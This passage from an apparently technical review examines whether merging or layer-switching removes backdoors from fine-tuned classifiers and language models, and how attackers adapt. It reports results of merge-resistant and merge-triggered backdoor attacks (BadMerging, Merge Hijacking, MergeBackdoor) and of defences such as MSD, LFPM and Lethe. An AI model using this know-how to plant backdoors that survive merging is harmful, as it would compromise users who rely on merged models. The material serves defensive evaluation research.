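The losses in this identity have signs and directions, so they can cancel. For example, if uᵢ = 5, vᵢ = −5, uⱼ = −5 and vⱼ = 5, both source models have zero loss because the layers within each model compensate for each other. The switched models have losses of +10 and −10, so both are badly wrong. The identity still holds because both sides are zero, so it doesn't limit the loss of either switched model.

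The loss from averaging is bounded in this simplified network because it is half the sum in the identity. Its size can't exceed the mean size of the two sources' losses, and the loss itself can't exceed that of the worse switched model. Like the theorem, the identity leaves out products of two updates. If they were included, its two sides would generally differ.

The definition of loss is also a problem because it counts every change from the pretrained network as damage, even though fine-tuning teaches the network to sort reviews. By this measure, a pretrained network that has not been trained on the task has perfect utility.

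Li and colleagues recognise that the identity covers only the pair, so they measured individual losses in 1,000 simulated pairs of networks. After dividing each loss by the size of the pretrained output, they found that the switched models' losses were 0.014 lower than the sources' on average, and at worst 0.031 higher. But the simulated updates were random, so the layers did not tend to compensate for each other as they do in the example. In real fine-tuning the layers train together and may come to depend on each other. The losses on TinyImageNet and ResNet-18 are better evidence of how much switching can reduce clean utility.

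### Generative models need more than one score

A single accuracy figure leaves out even more for a chat assistant or a general language model. Li and colleagues tested MSD only on classification, so the effect of switching on generated text is unknown. Studies of other changes to language models show what an evaluator should measure.

One step is to report each task separately. Yuan and colleagues merged three Llama-3-8B models, each fine-tuned for a different task, and then repeated the merge with a malicious model in place of one of them. The clean scores, in per cent, were:

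| Task | Clean model alone | Merge of clean models | Merge with the malicious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 80.8 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.8 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 87.0 | 85.8 | 84.8 |
| Average | 85.9 | 82.7 | 81.3 |

Merging lowered scores by 3 points on average even without an attacker, so a user who saw a drop would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. The malicious model lowered the average by another 1.5 points, mostly on MRPC, the task it was advertised as performing. With only 500 test examples per task, an unpaired test cannot detect even the 3.4-point drop on MRPC.

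Kübler and colleagues show how to combine paired results from several tasks. They compressed the memory that Llama-3.1 8B uses while generating text, which lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions in six benchmarks, though accuracy rose slightly on one of them. The compressed model would have passed a rule that tolerates losses of up to 2 points, although the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. In their simulations, pooling all the questions worked best when the damage was spread across tasks. When the damage was confined to one task, testing the largest drop worked better, with a correction for having picked the largest of several.

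The same approach would work for subgroups of users or inputs, but it would need more data. If a merge lowers accuracy by 10 points on a kind of review that makes up 5% of the total, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. About 44 of the 872 film reviews would belong to such a group, and the standard error for that group would be 3 points.

A model can also change a great deal without changing its score. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. In 145 of them the scores were identical, but in 128 of those the compressed model got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Some changes are harmless. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same settings, and rounding errors switched 1.3% of its answers between right and wrong. An evaluator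 should therefore run the original model twice and check whether the merged model differs from it by more than the two runs differ from each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind and sets limits in advance on how much change counts as equivalent.

Free text usually needs a graded score instead of right or wrong. For graded scores, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' scores to see how often chance alone produces as large a drop. If the evaluator samples several answers to each question, those answers are not independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work in which standard errors accounting for this dependence were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

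The scoring rule can affect measured utility more than the merge does. Singh rescored the same model outputs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

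## Can a backdoor survive merging by design?

A backdoor can survive merging if the attacker designs it to. Attackers who knew neither the partner models nor the merge rule have kept attack success rates of about 90% or more in merged image classifiers and language models, with little loss of clean accuracy. In one attack, the backdoor appears only after merging. Most of these attackers assumed that users merge models to gain abilities rather than to remove backdoors, so the results apply only partly to defensive merging. The best defence so far repairs the model after merging, but researchers have tested it only on images.

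### A trigger that the partners respond to as well

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who uploads one image classifier and waits for a user to merge it with others. The attacker has the public pretrained model and data for one task, but doesn't know the other tasks, the merge rule or the weight each model will get. All the models are versions of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes, so one merged model can handle many tasks. In the main experiments, the user merges six models, each trained for a different task, such as classifying cars, traffic signs or pets.

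The attacker may target its own task or another contributor's. In the second case, for example, it uploads a CIFAR-100 classifier but wants the merged model to label car pictures containing the trigger as "Acura RL", a class from the other contributor's data. The attacker has only a few pictures of that class.

The table gives results in per cent, with CIFAR-100 as the attacker's task. "Trigger alone" means the attacker's trigger is in the image but no model has a backdoor. Accuracy is the mean over the six tasks, with the backdoor aimed at the attacker's own task.

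| Merge rule | BadNets: ASR | Trigger alone: ASR | BadMerging, own task: ASR | BadMerging, other task: ASR | Accuracy: clean merge | Accuracy: with BadMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.2 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| TIES | 2.0 | 52.3 | 99.3 | 90.3 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| RegMean | 1.2 | 42.2 | 96.7 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| AdaMerging | 3.8 | 23.2 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
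| Surgery | 1.3 | 11.5 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 84.4 |

(RegMean matches the merged model's internal activations to those of its sources. AdaMerging and Surgery tune the merge on unlabelled images.)

Merging cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% in the uploaded model to at most 5%, but it hardly affected BadMerging. The "trigger alone" column suggests that this is because BadMerging's trigger exploits a weakness in the pretrained model, which every partner shares. Pawlak and colleagues call such triggers inherent. Averaging dilutes a backdoor only to the extent that the trigger works through the suspect model's own update.

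The toy example of dilution shows how much this matters. There the trigger added 6 to the suspect model's margin, and four models were enough to stop it. Suppose that 1.5 of the 6 now comes from the shared pretrained weights, which averaging leaves whole:

margin = −2 + 1.5 + 4.5 ÷ n

The attack now fails only with ten or more models. If the shared part were 2 or larger, the attack would succeed with any number of partners.

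An inherent trigger also changes the benign floor. With TIES, the floor for this trigger is 52%, so the planted backdoor accounts for less than half of the 99%. An evaluator who measured the floor on a single model could miss this effect, because the same trigger alone worked on only 0.5% of images in the attacker's model before merging. The floor should be measured on a merge of clean models made with the same merging rule.

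Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of merged tasks from two to eight, and the attack success rate on the attacker's own task fell only from 100% to 92.5%. This is weak evidence that merging more models doesn't dilute a backdoor, because task arithmetic gave each model a fixed weight of 0.3 instead of 1/n, so the attacker's weight didn't shrink as models were added.

### A language-model backdoor that spreads to other tasks

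In Merge Hijacking, a language-model study by Yuan and colleagues, the attacker also supplies one model without knowing the other models, their tasks or the merge rule. The attacker does know the base model and has some public datasets. The target output is a fixed word unrelated to any of the tasks, so a model without the backdoor would almost never produce it.

The victim merges the three Llama-3-8B models from the earlier discussion of clean utility. The table gives means over their three tasks, in per cent.

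| Merge rule | ASR | Clean score: clean merge | Clean score: malicious merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 100.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 92.2 | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| DARE | 94.3 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| DELLA | 96.1 | 82.8 | 81.7 |

The backdoor survived the last three rules, which discard part of each update before combining them. It also affected tasks other than the one the malicious model was advertised as performing. Under every rule, ASR differed by no more than two points across the three tasks, so a user can't confine the risk by using an untrusted model for only one of the merged abilities.

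An ordinary BadNets backdoor had an attack success rate of 100% in the uploaded model and 0% after every merge. The version of BadMerging adapted to Llama had a rate of 0% even before merging, so its failure afterwards doesn't show whether merging can stop it.

Yuan and colleagues report that their attack also withstood fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network and retrains it, and two defences applied while the model is running (paraphrasing the input and CleanGen). Merging first and cleaning up later is therefore not safe by default.

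### Models that look harmless until somebody merges them

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeBackdoor, an attack that works even if the user screens every model for backdoors and merges only those that pass. The attacker prepares several models so that none shows the backdoor by itself but their merge does. Across 12 datasets and three types of model (vision transformers, BERT and large language models), ASR was no better than random guessing before merging and close to 100% afterwards. Even the detectors given the most information found nothing wrong with the separate models.

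This is possible because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The average of two models can behave in a way that neither of them does, so the merge can have a high ASR even if every source has a low one.

For the film-review company, merging could create the backdoor it was supposed to remove. The company has to screen the merged classifier, and screen it again whenever it changes a partner or the merge rule. Nine models can be merged in 502 different combinations of two or more, and clean screening results for all nine don't show that any of those merges is free of backdoors. Screening the source models is still worthwhile because it may catch ordinary backdoors, but Wang and colleagues are right to call for audits of the whole merging process.

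The attack works only if the attacker's models end up in the same merge. Defenders can make this less likely by taking merge partners from unrelated, long-established uploaders. Choosing at random from a hub helps less, because an attacker can open several accounts.

### Merging for capability and merging for defence

In the main BadMerging and Merge Hijacking experiments, users merge models with different abilities. The film-review company instead merges several models that do the same job, which should make the attack harder. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 between updates for different tasks, while Pawlak and colleagues measured about 0.55 between updates for the same task. Every clean model in the film-review merge has also learned to call the triggered review positive, whereas often only one model in a six-task merge has learned the task under attack.

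The closest test of a defensive merge is by Pawlak and colleagues, who averaged one backdoored model with nine clean models for the same task. BadMerging kept an ASR of 27% on CIFAR-100 and 84% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure had a standard deviation of 12 points, so an attacker who makes several models and keeps the best could expect a higher ASR.

They also designed a stronger attack that combines several backdoors into one uploaded model. It raised ASR to 97% on CIFAR-100 and almost 100% on the ImageNet subset, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of a clean merge's. The same technique raised the ASR of a fixed-pattern BadNets backdoor from below 0.3% to 12% and 29%. Averaging with nine clean models therefore doesn't guarantee safety, even if the attacker doesn't know which models those are.

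An attacker who knows the partners and the merge rule has every option that an attacker without that knowledge has, and more, so for these merges the published ASRs are lower bounds on what an informed attacker could reach. The results may not apply to the film-review case, because the ten-model test used only images, where an attacker can adjust a trigger pixel by pixel, while a text trigger has to consist of words. They also don't show how well the same attacks would work against module switching, because the merge rules in the tables above all combine weights arithmetically.

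### A backdoor as a difference between weights

Pawlak and colleagues define a backdoor vector as

backdoor vector = weights of a backdoored model − weights of a clean model

where both models come from the same pretrained model and perform the same task. Adding this difference to a clean model puts the backdoor in, as their dilution test showed, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. An evaluator can also add two vectors together to see whether one attack reinforces another. It often does: reinforcement was strong between triggers in different positions on the image, and weaker between different target classes or tasks.

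However, a backdoor vector doesn't isolate the backdoor. Unless the two training runs behind it share their random choices, a good part of the vector may be ordinary variation in training. Two clean models from separate runs also differ. If their updates have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.56, as on CIFAR-100, the difference between them is √(2 × (1 − 0.56)) ≈ 0.94 times as long as one update.

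Similarity between backdoor vectors also needs careful interpretation. Pawlak and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72 between BadMerging vectors and 0.39 to 0.47 between BadNets vectors, and infer that inherent triggers share a structure. But subtracting two different clean models from the same third model gives vectors with a similarity of about 0.5, even if the third model has no backdoor, because the vectors share an endpoint. A fair comparison needs a separate backdoored model and a separate clean model for each vector, and a control made only from clean models.

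If backdoors do share a structure, a defender could plant a simple one, compute its vector and subtract it from the suspect merge without knowing the real trigger. With a white square as the stand-in trigger, this reduced BadMerging's ASR in the ten-model merges from 27% to 21% on CIFAR-100 and from 84% to 67% on the ImageNet subset, while lowering accuracy by less than half a point. It had almost no effect on the stronger combined attack from the same paper, whose ASR remained at 95% and 99.8%. The paper describes the defence as effective against unknown threats, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

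### Repairing the merged model

Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), the defence in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, treats removing the backdoor as one more task to merge in. The defender has the merged model, the pretrained model and 10,000 general photographs, but doesn't know the trigger or which source model is malicious.

The defender first separates the merged model's features into a part that it needs for classification and a part that it doesn't. Next, the defender looks for a change to the input that strongly affects the second part and leaves the first alone, as a trigger might. This serves as a substitute for the unknown trigger. The defender then trains an anti-backdoor model to classify correctly despite the worst variations of that change, and merges it with the suspect model:

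repaired weights = (1 − α) × merged weights + α × anti-backdoor weights

During training, LFPM blends the two models' features instead of their weights. The justification is that models that start from the same pretrained weights often behave almost linearly, so blending features has nearly the same effect as blending weights. The paper bounds the difference between the two by α(1 − α) ÷ 2, times the squared distance between the models, times a limit on curvature. The bound is largest at α = 0.5.

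The tests used six-task CLIP merges and two attacks, BadMerging and LoBAM. LoBAM is meant for attackers who only have the resources to train a small add-on to the model. Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage for the targeted task, and accuracy is the mean percentage over all six tasks.

| Defence | BadMerging: ASR | BadMerging: accuracy | LoBAM: ASR | LoBAM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
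| None | 98.4 | 63.6 | 86.1 | 58.4 |
| Subtracting a backdoor vector | 64.2 | 42.9 | 8.6 | 38.8 |
| SAM | 10.0 | 40.6 | 3.2 | 53.7 |
| PAM | 4.4 | 46.7 | 3.1 | 52.2 |
| LFPM | 0.5 | 58.7 | 3.8 | 54.5 |

LFPM was clearly the best defence against BadMerging. Against LoBAM, it performed about as well as SAM and PAM, two general training methods that make a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Both used the substitute triggers from LFPM's first stage, so that stage may account for much of LFPM's performance. When the same researchers adapted an attack to LFPM, the ASR against it rose from 0.5% to 2.4%.

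The average understates how much accuracy LFPM removes on some tasks. Against BadMerging, LFPM lowered accuracy on satellite images (EuroSAT) from 62.2% to 45.7% and on traffic signs from 43.1% to 33.3%, while three of the other four tasks lost less than half a point. For someone who needs the merged model for satellite images, LFPM did not preserve its utility.

An apparently clean car classifier had an ASR of 79% on the BadMerging trigger before any merging. LFPM's 0.5% is far below that benign floor, so it must have removed an existing weakness as well as whatever the attacker added. The results on a larger CLIP model are easier to interpret because the car classifier alone had an ASR of only 0.4%. The backdoored merge had an ASR of 85%, nearly all of it introduced by merging, and LFPM reduced it to 0.9%.

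The choice of α is less well justified. The researchers used 0.5 against BadMerging and 0.8 against LoBAM, but a defender wouldn't know which attack it faced. They also found that, after LFPM's training, the near-linear behaviour held only for α from about 0.6 to 1. The theory therefore doesn't explain the good result against BadMerging at 0.5.

### Measuring ASR along the whole path

*From Parameters to Feature Space* proposes a metric, Path-ASR, that does not depend on a single α:

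Path-ASR = ∫ ASR(α) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

Path-ASR is the average ASR along the straight line between the backdoored merge (α = 0) and the anti-backdoor model alone (α = 1). LFPM had the lowest Path-ASR of the defences compared, against both attacks.

An evaluator can estimate the integral from three measurements by assuming that ASR changes in a straight line from one to the next:

Path-ASR ≈ ¼ ASR(0) + ½ ASR(0.5) + ¼ ASR(1)

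This example uses two repairs of the same merge. Repair A's first two values are close to LFPM's against BadMerging, and the other values are invented.

| Repair | ASR at α = 0 | ASR at α = 0.5 | ASR at α = 1 | Estimated Path-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 2% | 1% | 25.75% |
| B | 98% | 90% | 1% | 69.75% |

The two repairs look equally good at α = 1, but at α = 0.5 repair B leaves the backdoor almost intact. Testing only at α = 1 would miss this difference, and a defender may well have to choose a smaller α because the anti-backdoor model alone may perform poorly on the user's tasks.

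Three measurements give only a rough estimate. Of repair A's 25.75 points, 24.5 come from the undefended merge at α = 0. If ASR had already fallen to 2% at α = 0.1, a fourth measurement there would lower the estimate to about 7%. An evaluator should take more measurements wherever ASR changes quickly.

Path-ASR also gives equal weight to values of α that nobody would use. A defender deploys one model, so the highest ASR among the values of α that keep accuracy acceptable is a better guide to the risk. The line contains only blends of two sets of weights, so a defender who measured ASR along the line between a suspect classifier and its partner would cover their average but generally not models made by switching their layers.

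## How have merging-based defences fared against attackers who knew them?

Merging-based defences have faced few attackers who knew them, and the results are mixed. In a test of module switching (MSD), the defender used a different switching plan from the one the attacker knew. The prepared backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell to 21.3% under one replacement plan but rose to 57.5% under another. Lethe merges a suspect language model with one trained on clean data, and attackers who knew the method raised the ASR against it from 3.1% to about 15%. Each defence's designers also designed the attacks on it, and no attack targeted the whole defence.

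### An attacker who knew one of MSD's plans

Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew S1, the plan used in their main film-review experiments. The attacker concentrated a BadNet backdoor in the modules that S1 takes from the suspect model. The defender then merged this model with an ordinary inserted-sentence model, using S2 or S3 instead of S1. These two plans came from the same search as S1 but with different random seeds. The table compares the ASR (in per cent) of the adapted BadNet model with that of an ordinary one.

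| Merge | BadNet: ordinary | BadNet: adapted | Sentence: ordinary | Sentence: adapted | Mean: ordinary | Mean: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 56.3 | 59.8 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 31.9 | 34.5 |
| Plan S1 | 36.9 | not reported | 7.1 | not reported | 22.0 | not reported |
| Plan S2 | 39.0 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 23.5 | 14.3 |
| Plan S3 | 39.4 | 57.5 | 20.6 | 5.4 | 30.0 | 31.5 |

("Adapted" refers to the BadNet model in each merge. The inserted-sentence model is the same throughout.)

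The adapted backdoor worked 18 points more often than the ordinary one under S3, and 18 points less often under S2. The test used 444 triggered reviews, so each change is more than five standard errors, too large to be explained by sampling error. BadNet's average ASR over the two plans barely changed, from 39.2% to 39.4%, but the gap between the plans grew from less than half a point to 36 points. The defender's protection against the adapted backdoor therefore depended on which plan the search produced.

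The mean ASR for S3 understates how much adaptation helped the attacker. It rose by only 1.5 points because it includes the inserted-sentence backdoor, whose ASR fell from 20.6% to 5.4%. An evaluator therefore has to look at the adapted backdoor separately.

The inserted sentence's ASR fell surprisingly far, given that nobody had changed that model. The selection step may be responsible. If the defender kept one of MSD's two candidates in the ordinary test and the other in the adapted test, the two merged models would contain different parts of both backdoors, which could raise one ASR and lower the other. Li and colleagues don't report which candidate they kept in this test or how the rejected one performed, so some of BadNet's 18-point rise may not be due to the attacker's preparation.

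### The missing test of the known plan

The table has no result for S1 against the attacker who prepared for S1, although that is the most direct test of the threat and may be the most common case in practice. Li and colleagues say they will release their plans, and they present reuse as an advantage of MSD because each merge takes 16 seconds once a plan exists, whereas by their count DARE needs a new 2.5-hour search for every pair of models. A company that follows this advice will probably download and use S1.

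The result of that test is hard to predict. All the prepared modules would end up in one of S1's two candidates. The backdoor might survive almost intact in that candidate and largely disappear from the other. The defence would then depend on the selection step, which sometimes chose the worse candidate even with ordinary backdoors.

The attacker in this test did nothing to manipulate the selection step. An attacker who knew how that step compares the candidates would try to make the dangerous one look safer. The selection step is an obvious target because much of MSD's advantage over averaging came from it.

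The test also covers only one pair of models, on one dataset and one architecture. Both triggers add fixed words to the text, the kind of trigger MSD handles best. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test with a clean partner or with the synonym and sentence-structure triggers.

### Does a new plan solve the problem?

Li and colleagues reply that the defender isn't tied to one plan. If an attacker learns S1, the defender can run the search again with another seed. This takes little effort and removes the attacker's exact target, but it gives less protection than it seems to.

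If the attacker has prepared 72 of the 144 modules in RoBERTa-large, the number S1 takes from each source, any new two-model plan divides those 72 between its two candidates. The candidates average 36 prepared modules each, so at least one always has 36 or more. A new plan therefore can't keep the attacker's modules out of both candidates. It can only break up the connections between those modules and leave the selection step to pick the better candidate.

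The published overlap figure shows how uneven the division can be. S1, S2 and S3 all agree at only 10 of the 144 positions. Because there are only two sources, exactly two of the three plans agree at each of the other 134. An average pair of plans therefore agrees at (3 × 10 + 134) ÷ 3, or about 55, positions, which is 38% of the total. So when a defender replaces one of these plans with another, one candidate typically matches the old plan at 38% of positions, and the opposite candidate, which exchanges the two models, matches it at 62%. If the defender kept the low-overlap candidate under S2 and the high-overlap one under S3, that might account for the contrast between 21.3% and 57.5%, though the paper doesn't give the figures needed to check this.

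New plans also vary in quality. Without adaptation, S3 left a mean ASR of 30.0%, compared with 31.9% for averaging, a difference within sampling error. Against the adapted BadNet backdoor, S3 left 57.5% and averaging left 59.8%. In either case, a defender who drew S3 would have gained almost nothing over averaging, and could not have known this without the trigger.

The attacker can also run the search. The code is public, and at 2.6 hours per plan, one desktop computer could produce 100 plans in about 11 days. The attacker could then aim for a backdoor that works under most of them instead of preparing for S1 alone. Athalye and colleagues used the same approach to defeat an image defence that randomly resized and padded pictures. A backdoor that survives most switching plans may be much harder to build and may reduce clean accuracy or ASR. Li and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor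 is possible, so their experiment supports only the claim that preparing for one plan doesn't reliably defeat another.

### Simpler changes worked as well as adaptation

Other results in the same paper suggest that the adaptive attack was weak. A good adaptive attack should achieve an ASR at least as high as that of the best fixed attack in the same setting, and this one did not.

An attacker can simply poison less data. When Li and colleagues merged the same two kinds of backdoored model at a poisoning rate of 1% instead of 20%, ASR after MSD rose from 36.9% to 57.4% for BadNet and from 7.1% to 44.4% for the inserted sentence. BadNet's result practically matches the adapted backdoor's best, and it required no knowledge of the defender's plan. Both models used the lower rate, so the experiment doesn't show what one attacker could achieve alone. BadNet's ASR reached 70.6% in another merge,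 with a synonym model and a poisoning rate of 10%.

Changing the target label had an even larger effect. In the main experiments, both backdoors make the classifier answer "negative", and the inserted-sentence backdoor almost never works after the merge. Li and colleagues also merged a model whose inserted-sentence backdoor targeted "positive" with a BadNet model that targeted "negative". The inserted sentence then had an ASR of 65.9% after MSD and 71.2% after averaging. They describe MSD as effective here because its mean ASR over the two backdoors was 43.0%, against 59.2% for averaging, but the "positive" backdoor still worked about two times in three after MSD.

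The paper reports a benign floor of 2.2% for the "negative" target but none for "positive", which could differ. A clean model that gets 95.9% of reviews right is unlikely to classify close to 66% of negative reviews as positive, so most of this ASR presumably comes from the backdoor. The attacker can choose both the poisoning rate and the target label, so MSD's worst case on film reviews is at least as bad as these figures, even if the attacker gains nothing from the plan.

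### Adaptive-Patch was not built for MSD

The second attack in Li and colleagues' section on adaptive attacks is Adaptive-Patch, the companion of Adaptive-Blend. It targets clustering, which MSD doesn't use to find poisoned data. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and use the attack as a harder backdoor, which they expect to create a more complex shortcut.

They merged vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, with these results (ASR in per cent):

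| Models merged | Backdoor | No defence | Averaging | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet + Adaptive-Patch | BadNet | 97.3 | 24.3 | 13.9 |
| BadNet + Adaptive-Patch | Adaptive-Patch | 86.1 | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| BATT + Adaptive-Patch | BATT | 99.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| BATT + Adaptive-Patch | Adaptive-Patch | 86.1 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

In the first pair, switching lowered the mean ASR from 20.9% to 15.2%. About nine tenths of that drop came from BadNet, whose ASR fell by 10 points, while Adaptive-Patch's fell by only 1. In the second pair, averaging and switching did equally well against Adaptive-Patch. So the experiment shows that merging suppresses Adaptive-Patch, but provides very little evidence that switching suppresses it better than averaging.

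It is also unclear how much of the backdoor remains, because Li and colleagues don't report a clean model's ASR for Adaptive-Patch. That rate was about 10% for three of their other four CIFAR-10 triggers. If it is similar here, Adaptive-Patch lost nearly all its effect in the second merge and kept a little in the first. But BATT's ASR of about 1% in this test is far below the 7.7% that a clean model scored in the main experiments, so the clean-model rates from those experiments may not apply here. Clean accuracy was about 98.5% with either method.

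### A defender who trains the partner model

The information-conflict defence that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024 avoids some of the problems with downloaded partners, because the defender trains the partner. It also applies to a different setting, where a user sends a training dataset to an outside company that fine-tunes a language model and returns it, possibly with a backdoor. The user still has the original data, so they can train a second model on a small part of it and merge the two. In the toy example of dilution, this partner gives the correct answer with or without the trigger. The defence then adds text to each prompt, meant to contradict whatever the backdoor taught the model.

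*Lethe*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, appears to be the published version of this defence. The two papers share their first two authors, several other authors, the two-step design and much of the wording, and the algorithm titles in *Lethe* still include "information conflict". *Lethe* calls the idea "knowledge dilution" and makes two changes to the method.

One change is to the prompt step. In 2024, an outside language model wrote or altered the added text. Lethe picks out keywords from the input and adds their definitions from WordNet, a public dictionary database. The other change is to the merge rule. The earlier version took a weighted average, while Lethe follows an arc between the two sets of weights:

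merged weights = [sin((1 − t)φ) × suspect weights + sin(tφ) × clean weights] ÷ sin φ

Here φ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t sets the clean model's share. When the angle is small, the merge is almost a weighted average. At φ = 0.1 radians and t = 0.5, it multiplies each model's weights by 0.5006 instead of 0.5. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually differ by a small angle, so results on weighted averaging probably also apply to Lethe's merge.

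### What Lethe's adaptive tests found

Chen and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 language model that sorted Twitter messages into six emotions. Both attacks build on CBA, a fixed attack that spreads its trigger over several parts of the prompt and works only when every part of the trigger is present.

The first attacker knew that the defender would merge in a clean model, so it trained its own clean model and altered the backdoored weights to offset the expected merge. In the toy example, this would make the merged model less sure of the correct answer, so a weakened trigger could still change that answer. The second attacker knew the dictionary and designed the backdoor around the definitions that Lethe would add. All figures are percentages.

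| Attack | ASR before Lethe | ASR after Lethe | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBA | 100.0 | 3.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| Adapted to the merge | 100.0 | 15.3 | 92.5 | 89.3 |
| Adapted to the added text | 100.0 | 13.5 | 93.2 | 91.3 |

The paper's text gives a different result for the first attack, a fall from 99.70% to 8.59%, which may be left over from the earlier version of the defence. The table is the better guide to Lethe because its figures for ordinary CBA match those in the main experiments. Its result is also less favourable to the defence.

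Chen and colleagues conclude that Lethe is robust because it still removes most of the backdoor. It does so for these two attacks, and an ASR of 15% is far below 100%, but adaptation made the surviving backdoor four to five times as effective. The rise of 10 to 12 points is too large to be sampling error, since the dataset has 2,000 test messages. Among the five fixed attacks on the same model and dataset, the highest ASR after Lethe was 5.2%. Unlike in the test of MSD, the adaptive attacks revealed a weakness that the fixed ones had not.

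The first adapted attack also caused Lethe to lower clean accuracy by 3.2 points, whereas Lethe had raised it by 1.7 points after the ordinary attack. The defended model made about 43% more errors on clean data than the model the user received. The user has clean data and might notice the loss, but could not tell whether it came from an attack or from the merge itself.

### What Lethe's tests left out

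Both attacks target only one of Lethe's two steps, although an attacker who has read the paper knows about both. The steps also depend on each other. In a separate experiment with ordinary CBA on the same task, the merge alone reduced ASR only to 12.9%, and the added text brought it down to 3.1%. An attack that weakened both steps together might therefore achieve an ASR considerably higher than 15.3%, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

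This also makes it hard to tell how well the merge alone withstands an informed attacker. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 15.3% success rate for adapted attacks was measured against the merge alone or with the added text as well. The column is labelled with Lethe's name, which suggests that the added text was in use. If so, the merge alone would probably have left more than 15.3% of the adapted attacks working. If not, the figure should be compared with 12.9%, and adapting hardly helped the attacker.

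The attacker also stopped early. The adapted model had slightly higher clean accuracy than the ordinary backdoored one and kept an ASR of 100%, so the adaptation had no visible downside before the defence was applied. An attacker in that position would normally strengthen the adaptation until clean accuracy or ASR fell. Chen and colleagues report only one strength of adaptation, as Hu and colleagues did in *DUP*, so readers can't tell whether 15.3% is close to the maximum.

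A benign floor would help here too. A clean model with about 92% accuracy misclassifies about 8% of messages, and those mistakes are spread over several emotions. The floor should therefore be well below 15%, unless the trigger confuses a clean model or the test set includes messages that already express the target emotion. Chen and colleagues could have measured it, because they also applied Lethe to models without a backdoor, but they reported only the clean accuracy of those models, which stayed between 91% and 93%.

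The adaptive tests cover one fixed attack, one model and one classification task, although Lethe is also meant for models that generate text. Its results on those models were weaker even when the attacker did not adapt. On a chat model built on DeepSeek-R1, a backdoor triggered by combinations of topics still had an ASR of 16.0% after Lethe. That figure comes from 100 test conversations, so its standard error is nearly 4 percentage points. The merge-resistant attack by Yuan and colleagues would be a natural next test, although their merges used models trained on other tasks, while Lethe merges the suspect model with one trained on the same task.

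If the defender trains the partner, an attacker can't plant the same backdoor in it by uploading several models. The film-review company would find it hard to benefit from this, because it has a hundred reviews and Lethe by default uses 10% of the training data, which was 1,600 labelled messages in these experiments. When Chen and colleagues replaced the real data with 1,600 examples written by GPT-5, Lethe's defence against ordinary CBA left an ASR of 6.7% and a clean accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 3.1% and 92.9% with real data. They did not test the artificial data against an adaptive attack.

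### Partners and data under the attacker's influence

Researchers have tested guided module substitution (GMS) under two conditions that an informed attacker might try to create. It failed completely when the partner model carried the same trigger words as the suspect model, but it still worked when its supposedly clean data was heavily poisoned. The failure matters more to the film-review company, because uploading a second classifier is far easier for an attacker than controlling most of a defender's data.

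Neither experiment included an attacker who trained the suspect model to mislead GMS. An attacker who knew that GMS looks for unusually confident predictions could try to keep the model's confidence on triggered inputs within the normal range. GMS would then have a weaker signal to use, even with an honest partner.

The same-backdoor test of GMS is harsher than Li and colleagues' collusion tests of MSD, which always included models with a different backdoor or the opposite target. Li and colleagues did not test the simplest form of collusion, in which both models in a two-model merge have the same trigger and target. Averaging and switching would probably both fail in that case.

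The table below shows what each attacker knew or controlled and the ASR after the defence. "Untested" marks a case that none of the experiments above covers. The figures come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

| What the attacker knew or controlled | Plain averaging | MSD | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|
| That someone will merge the model, but not the rule or the partners | 97% and almost 100% on two image datasets | Untested | Untested |
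| The method, but not the exact plan or partner | Untested | 21.3% or 57.5%, depending on the new plan | 15.3% |
| The exact switching plan in use | Does not apply | Untested | Does not apply |
| The search, used to prepare for many plans | Does not apply | Untested | Does not apply |
| The exact weights of the partner | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Half of the merged models, with the same backdoor | 56.3% to 74.0%, probably with exact copies | 32.0% to 51.1%, probably with exact copies | Does not apply: the defender trains the partner |
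| Every merged model, with the same trigger and target | Untested | Untested | Does not apply: the defender trains the partner |
| The step that supplements the merge | Does not apply | Untested (candidate selection) | 13.5% (added text) |
| The merge and the supplementary step, attacked together | Does not apply | Untested | Untested |

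## How should a defender test layer switching against an informed attacker?

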